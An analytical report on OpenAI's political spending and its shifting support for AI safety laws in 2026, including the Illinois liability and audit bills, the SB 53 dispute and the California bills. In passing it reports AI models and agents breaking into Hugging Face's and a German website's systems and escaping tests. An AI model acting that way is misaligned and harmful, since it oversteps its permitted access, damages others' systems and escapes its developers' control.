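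In 2026 Brockman and five other technology executives signed Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement for their companies, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their AI tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

The agreement is weak evidence that Brockman wants binding regulation. A company can sign a voluntary promise and still oppose a law requiring the same thing, so his signature fits both his post and LTF's programme. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance, the rival super PAC, told Rozen that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks, while funding opponents of the candidates who would regulate them.

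The signature weakens the distinction between Brockman's private politics and his work, because he represented OpenAI to the federal government on AI safety a year after paying to influence which politicians would make AI law. Bruce Freed, who leads the Center for Political Accountability, told Fearn that a company's board should consider the risk to its reputation when an executive's personal giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests.

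### The employees on the other side

Some OpenAI employees did not accept that the donations were only a personal matter for Brockman. They pressed Lehane about LTF at the meeting in May, and the June statement followed. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and said he disliked much of what he had heard about the group. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said employees could now show it to congressional staff, which suggests he had found or feared that people in Congress thought LTF spoke for the company.

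Ten days after the statement, Brockman told employees he felt "terrible" that LTF "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction for them. His message suggests that concern for OpenAI at least contributed to his decision to stop giving. The Guardrails Alliance attributed the decision to pressure from inside and outside the company. Brockman explained himself to his colleagues, though not to the public, so he did not treat the matter as purely private.

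Wolfe and two other researchers, Gabriel Wu and Julie Steele, gave $5,000 each to the Guardrails Alliance. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the research engineer who gave the group $200,000, had given the same amount to Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores. His known donations to super PACs and candidates totaled at least $428,000. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to the campaigns of Bores, Rutinel and Scott Wiener.

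These gifts do not make the Guardrails Alliance an OpenAI project any more than Brockman's gift makes LTF one. The two cases differ, though, because Brockman can set company policy and a research engineer cannot. The Guardrails Alliance had also raised far less money, about $742,000 by the end of June, compared with nearly $76 million for LTF's main super PAC.

Both groups spent money on one race, in North Carolina's 1st congressional district. LTF's network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary, and the Guardrails Alliance then spent $612,000 against her in the general election, according to White. OpenAI's president and some of its researchers thus helped fund opposite sides. Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis.

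## OpenAI's support for state safety laws in 2026

By the end of May 2026, while Leading the Future was still paying for advertisements against the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, OpenAI had endorsed a stricter safety bill in Illinois. By September it was backing frontier safety laws in three states, four more bills in California and mandatory rules from Congress. An endorsement is good evidence against the charge that OpenAI's support for regulation is insincere only if OpenAI gave it while the bill could still fail and the bill would require the company to do something new.

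### The Illinois liability bill

The first Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, SB 3444, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Critical harms included death or serious injury to 100 or more people, at least $1 billion of property damage, and the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

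SB 3444 would have required victims of a disaster to prove recklessness or intent, not merely a lack of reasonable care. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quoted two law professors who criticised this. Anat Lior of Drexel University said a company's state of mind does not usually matter when it does highly dangerous work. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". Developers would have had to publish a safety plan to gain almost complete protection, but the bill included no way to enforce the plan.

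Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf. She warned of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and called for a single federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill partly fitted that argument because it would have stopped applying if Congress passed an overlapping law. But wanting uniform rules does not explain why a careless developer should avoid paying for the damage it causes.

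There is a reasonable case for limiting liability, because the damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt a company and the fear of them might keep useful models off the market. Legislators could offer protection in exchange for strict safety rules, but SB 3444 offered it in exchange for publishing documents similar to those California law already required OpenAI to publish. The bill also differed greatly from Altman's 2023 testimony, when he wanted companies to bear clear responsibility for harm.

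OpenAI backed SB 3444, which Anthropic opposed. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, a stronger bill in the same legislature that would have required developers to publish safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model seriously harmed a child.

### The switch to SB 315

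OpenAI still supported SB 3444 in mid-April, but by 28 May it had dropped its support and endorsed SB 315, written by state representative Daniel Didech. Staff had objected to SB 3444 that spring. Transformer reported that they had a tense meeting with Lehane, but its account comes from one unnamed employee.

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the third state law on frontier safety, on 7 July. All three apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, compares them in detail.

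| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 7 July 2026 |
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the safety framework and audits |
| **Published safety framework** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
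| **Deadline if there is imminent danger to life** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Registration with the state** | No | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident in which a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Each developer decides how to assess and reduce these risks and must publish its decisions. None of the laws requires a developer to get the state's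 permission before releasing a model.

The main new duty in Illinois is the audit. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own plan, and must describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents and, within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, publish a summary and a redacted copy. Altman's proposal to the Senate was more demanding because auditors would have measured models against safety standards set by the government.

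Latham & Watkins expected companies that already complied with the California and New York laws to need only modest changes to meet the other duties. The firm thought the audits would be harder to arrange, because few organisations have both auditing experience and technical knowledge of frontier models. Illinois can treat a company as compliant if it follows a federal rule that the state considers substantially equivalent. Requiring a rule avoids the main fault of Lehane's 2025 proposal to California, under which a voluntary agreement would have been enough.

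#### When OpenAI gave its support

In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" all three laws, but did not say when. The company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and, according to Calvin, pressed Governor Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act. It does not appear to have endorsed either bill before the governor signed it. In April 2026 a spokesperson told Munis that OpenAI had collaborated with legislators in California and New York to pass safety frameworks and penalties, which overstates how cooperative that lobbying was. Praising the two laws in 2026 required little of OpenAI, since it had to obey them anyway.

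OpenAI backed SB 315 at least nearly six weeks before Pritzker signed it, when he could still have vetoed it. The legislature had passed the bill by 28 May, so OpenAI's support may have come late. But OpenAI endorsed a duty that no other state had imposed on it, and it had just been supporting a bill that required far less.

### The alleged violation of SB 53

In early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The Midas Project was one of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), Altman had said the model was the company's first to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow this framework,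 which is the company's own safety plan.

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring any model in that category to have extra safeguards against dangers such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, lacked that autonomy. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Calvin wrote that he had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

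OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project doubted the result because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

The Attorney General's office declined to say whether it was investigating, and it does not appear to have brought a case, so the allegation remains unproven. Even if OpenAI's reading was correct, the company explained it only when it released the model, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. Under the law, a company may adopt almost any safety plan and revise it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

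An independent auditor could have examined this dispute and published a view. So when OpenAI endorsed SB 315 three months later, it was accepting outside scrutiny of the kind of judgement its critics had just attacked it for.

### Reverse federalism and its limits

On 15 July, eight days after Pritzker signed SB 315, Lehane explained reverse federalism in an essay on OpenAI's website. If states pass matching laws, he argued, they create a national standard in practice, which Congress can then more easily write into federal law. He wanted states to agree on three elements: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. California had set the basic disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added verification.

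Lehane also said states should not manage significant national security risks or conduct "highly technical reviews", because federal experts have more resources and access to classified systems. He warned that further additions could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws. He said this would divert developers' resources from safety, especially at small companies, although the state laws mainly apply to large ones.

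A state that followed this advice would copy Illinois's law and go no further. It could require a company to publish its plan for preventing a biological attack, for example, but would leave the federal government to test whether the company's model could help someone carry one out. In July 2026 federal testing was still voluntary. Lehane wanted Congress to strengthen it, but until Congress acted, his division of labour left neither level of government legally bound to do this testing.

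The essay fits the prediction that a company seeking regulatory capture would promote the laws that suit it as a template and resist costly additions. The audit requirement fits less well, because OpenAI could have offered California's law, which has none, as the template. Lehane also supported audits in a frontier safety bill that the Massachusetts legislature was still considering. By September he was more flexible, writing that harmonisation "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

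### The request to strengthen SB 53

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026, but the company did so anyway. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the law generally requires a company to report a loss of control only if it leads to injuries or damage. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's.

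On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to close this gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, called OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to request changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development and monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

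This request went beyond the three elements Lehane had listed in July. It would have imposed a new legal duty on OpenAI at the stage when the company has the most control over a model and outsiders know the least about it. Monitoring models before release could also prevent harm that an incident report only describes afterwards. But the request was narrow. OpenAI proposed rules against the sort of accident it had just had, and did not ask for an outside body to decide whether a model was safe enough to train or release.

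Quick action was also unlikely because California's legislature had to finish passing bills by 31 August, ten days after OpenAI published its request. Legislators do not appear to have amended SB 53 in that time. The law gives them a reason to return to it, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the Governor of California (2025). On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

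### The four California bills

On 9 September, Lehane endorsed four more California bills, all of which the legislature had already passed. The table shows whom each one mainly regulates.

| Bill | What it does | Who has new duties | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for approving independent organisations that assess AI systems | Organisations that want approval | Signed on 9 September |
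| AB 1405 | Creates a state registry of AI auditors, with rules on their independence | Auditors | Signed on 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for children's use of companion chatbots | Chatbot companies | Very probably signed on 10 September |
| AB 1864 | Requires screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | Gene-synthesis companies and equipment makers | Signed on 30 September |

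Under SB 813's voluntary framework, AI developers do not have to use the organisations the law creates, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author. AB 1405 requires the state to open its auditor registry by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from carrying out covered audits from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The two laws could make future audits more trustworthy, but neither requires OpenAI to hire an auditor for its frontier models.

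The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, arguing that a separate California system could fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047. Lehane still preferred federal rules on independent assessments, but he thought that until Congress acted, California could show how they might work.

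SB 1119 is the only one of the four that clearly imposes substantial duties on OpenAI. Lehane said the company had signalled its support shortly before, and that the bill built on protections already in ChatGPT. The bill had three authors and wide bipartisan support, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. On 10 September, Newsom enacted 13 laws to protect children online. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reported that these laws included limits on teenagers' interactions with chatbots. SB 1119 was very probably one of the 13.

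AB 1864 deals with biological threats, which OpenAI had told Wiener in 2024 were a federal responsibility. The bill requires companies to follow federal screening standards rather than separate Californian ones. Newsom approved it (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

OpenAI's endorsements probably made little difference to these bills, because legislators had already finished work on them and Newsom signed two on the day Lehane announced his support. The endorsements are better evidence of the position the company wanted to be seen to hold in September than of help to the bills' sponsors.

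### The September proposals and Altman's 2023 plan

Lehane's main request that day was for Congress to require common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports from the few laboratories that build the most capable models. He also wanted the government to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems would develop more capable successors without human direction. OpenAI said this was not yet happening and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

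Two of the three points that Altman gave Senator Kennedy in 2023 reappear in some form in the 2026 proposals. Altman wanted independent auditors, and Lehane wanted independent assessments. Altman wanted models to pass safety tests, while Lehane wanted testing standards and "shared safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop. The 2026 proposals also include several duties that Altman's points lacked, such as reporting incidents and monitoring models during development.

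Lehane did not repeat Altman's proposal for an agency that could refuse or revoke a company's licence. He wanted CAISI to lead the testing of advanced models, but he did not ask Congress to give it power over releases. He wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work itself if it could not make a system safe enough. If Congress made the safety bars binding and gave an official power to enforce them, the result could come close to a licence, but Lehane did not propose such a power.

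His third proposal was for laboratories to agree on voluntary standards without waiting for the government. Wiener, Bores and Didech, who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws, had asked for something similar five days earlier. They wanted AI companies to negotiate an agreement on the pace of development and let outsiders verify it, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They described it as an emergency measure alongside legislation, because AI was advancing faster than governments could act. OpenAI's support for voluntary standards therefore does not by itself suggest that it wanted to avoid binding ones.

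### The plans for after the midterms

On 1 November, VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI would begin a new policy campaign after the elections, during the lame-duck session of Congress that opened on 9 November. The campaign would use proposals that Lehane's team had been collecting since August. Lehane said people would hear more about "speed limits", his term for mandatory safeguards to keep humans in control of the most powerful systems.

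The phrase recalls the 2023 post in which Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested a yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities. In the interview, Lehane did not say how anyone would measure the speed of AI development or who would enforce a limit. Much of the rest of the campaign concerned other matters, including OpenAI's plans to offer commitments to towns near its data centres, propose state laws giving residents a say in such projects, and rename the buildings "AI compute campuses".

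By early December the outgoing Congress had not passed the mandatory safeguards that OpenAI wanted.

### Why OpenAI moved

OpenAI's support for SB 315 is hard to explain as lip service, because the company endorsed an expensive, enforceable duty before it became law. Its reasons still affect how reliable that support is, since some would last longer than others.

Lehane attributed OpenAI's support for the four California bills to AI becoming more capable, which fits their timing. In August, OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold that could let it carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and the company paused some work on it. But OpenAI had already endorsed SB 315 in May. In April, it had backed the liability shield even though it had declared GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk two months earlier, so growing capabilities alone did not make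 it favour strict laws that spring.

The Hugging Face incident is the most convincing explanation for the August request, which followed within weeks and addressed the same danger. Embarrassment may also have contributed. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that rogue OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring, and that company officials had known for weeks without making it public. In September, after OpenAI's silence had become news, Lehane called for a law requiring companies to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems their models had broken into.

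Staff pressure fits the switch in Illinois better than either of these causes. It is less clear that employees had much influence later in the year. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, one of whom believed they were dismissed for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That belief does not establish why OpenAI acted, but it is a reason to be cautious about crediting staff with a lasting change of policy.

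OpenAI also had political reasons to support these laws. It expanded its policy team in September as legislators of both parties stepped up efforts to regulate AI, according to Curi (2026) in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. A month later, in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, Gold (2026) described industry leaders preparing for a Democratic Congress. Lehane spoke of the public's "incredible anxiety" and expected AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election.

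OpenAI might have wanted to be seen supporting safety laws because of public hostility, and hurried because elections were approaching. Urgent danger could have been a reason for Congress to act before adjourning, but acting then would also have settled the rules before Democrats took over. Hashim and Irwin reported that some Democrats feared Republicans would use the lame-duck session to push through a bill of their own choosing. OpenAI's response to the new Congress's bills will therefore be better evidence of its motives than its support for action in 2026.

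The planned share offering is a weaker explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez suggested that asking for stronger rules could help OpenAI show investors and regulators that it favours safe development. Investors also tend to prefer predictable rules and limited liability, which could explain both OpenAI's support for the April bill and its later requests for a national standard. But nobody at OpenAI has publicly connected its endorsements with the offering. Anthropic was preparing its own offering and had been more supportive of strict state laws than OpenAI since at least 2024, so planning to sell shares does not determine a company's view of regulation.

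OpenAI could also gain an advantage over rivals, particularly from the changes it requested to SB 53. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, it said its new security measures had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having already paid for such measures, OpenAI stood to benefit if competitors had to do the same. Small start-ups would mostly have been exempt, so the burden would have fallen on large rivals such as Anthropic and Meta. Their models had also broken out of tests, and the public would have been safer if those companies had to monitor them more closely. Self-interest may have influenced the request, but under Wei and colleagues' definition it would be capture only if the public would have been worse off as a result.
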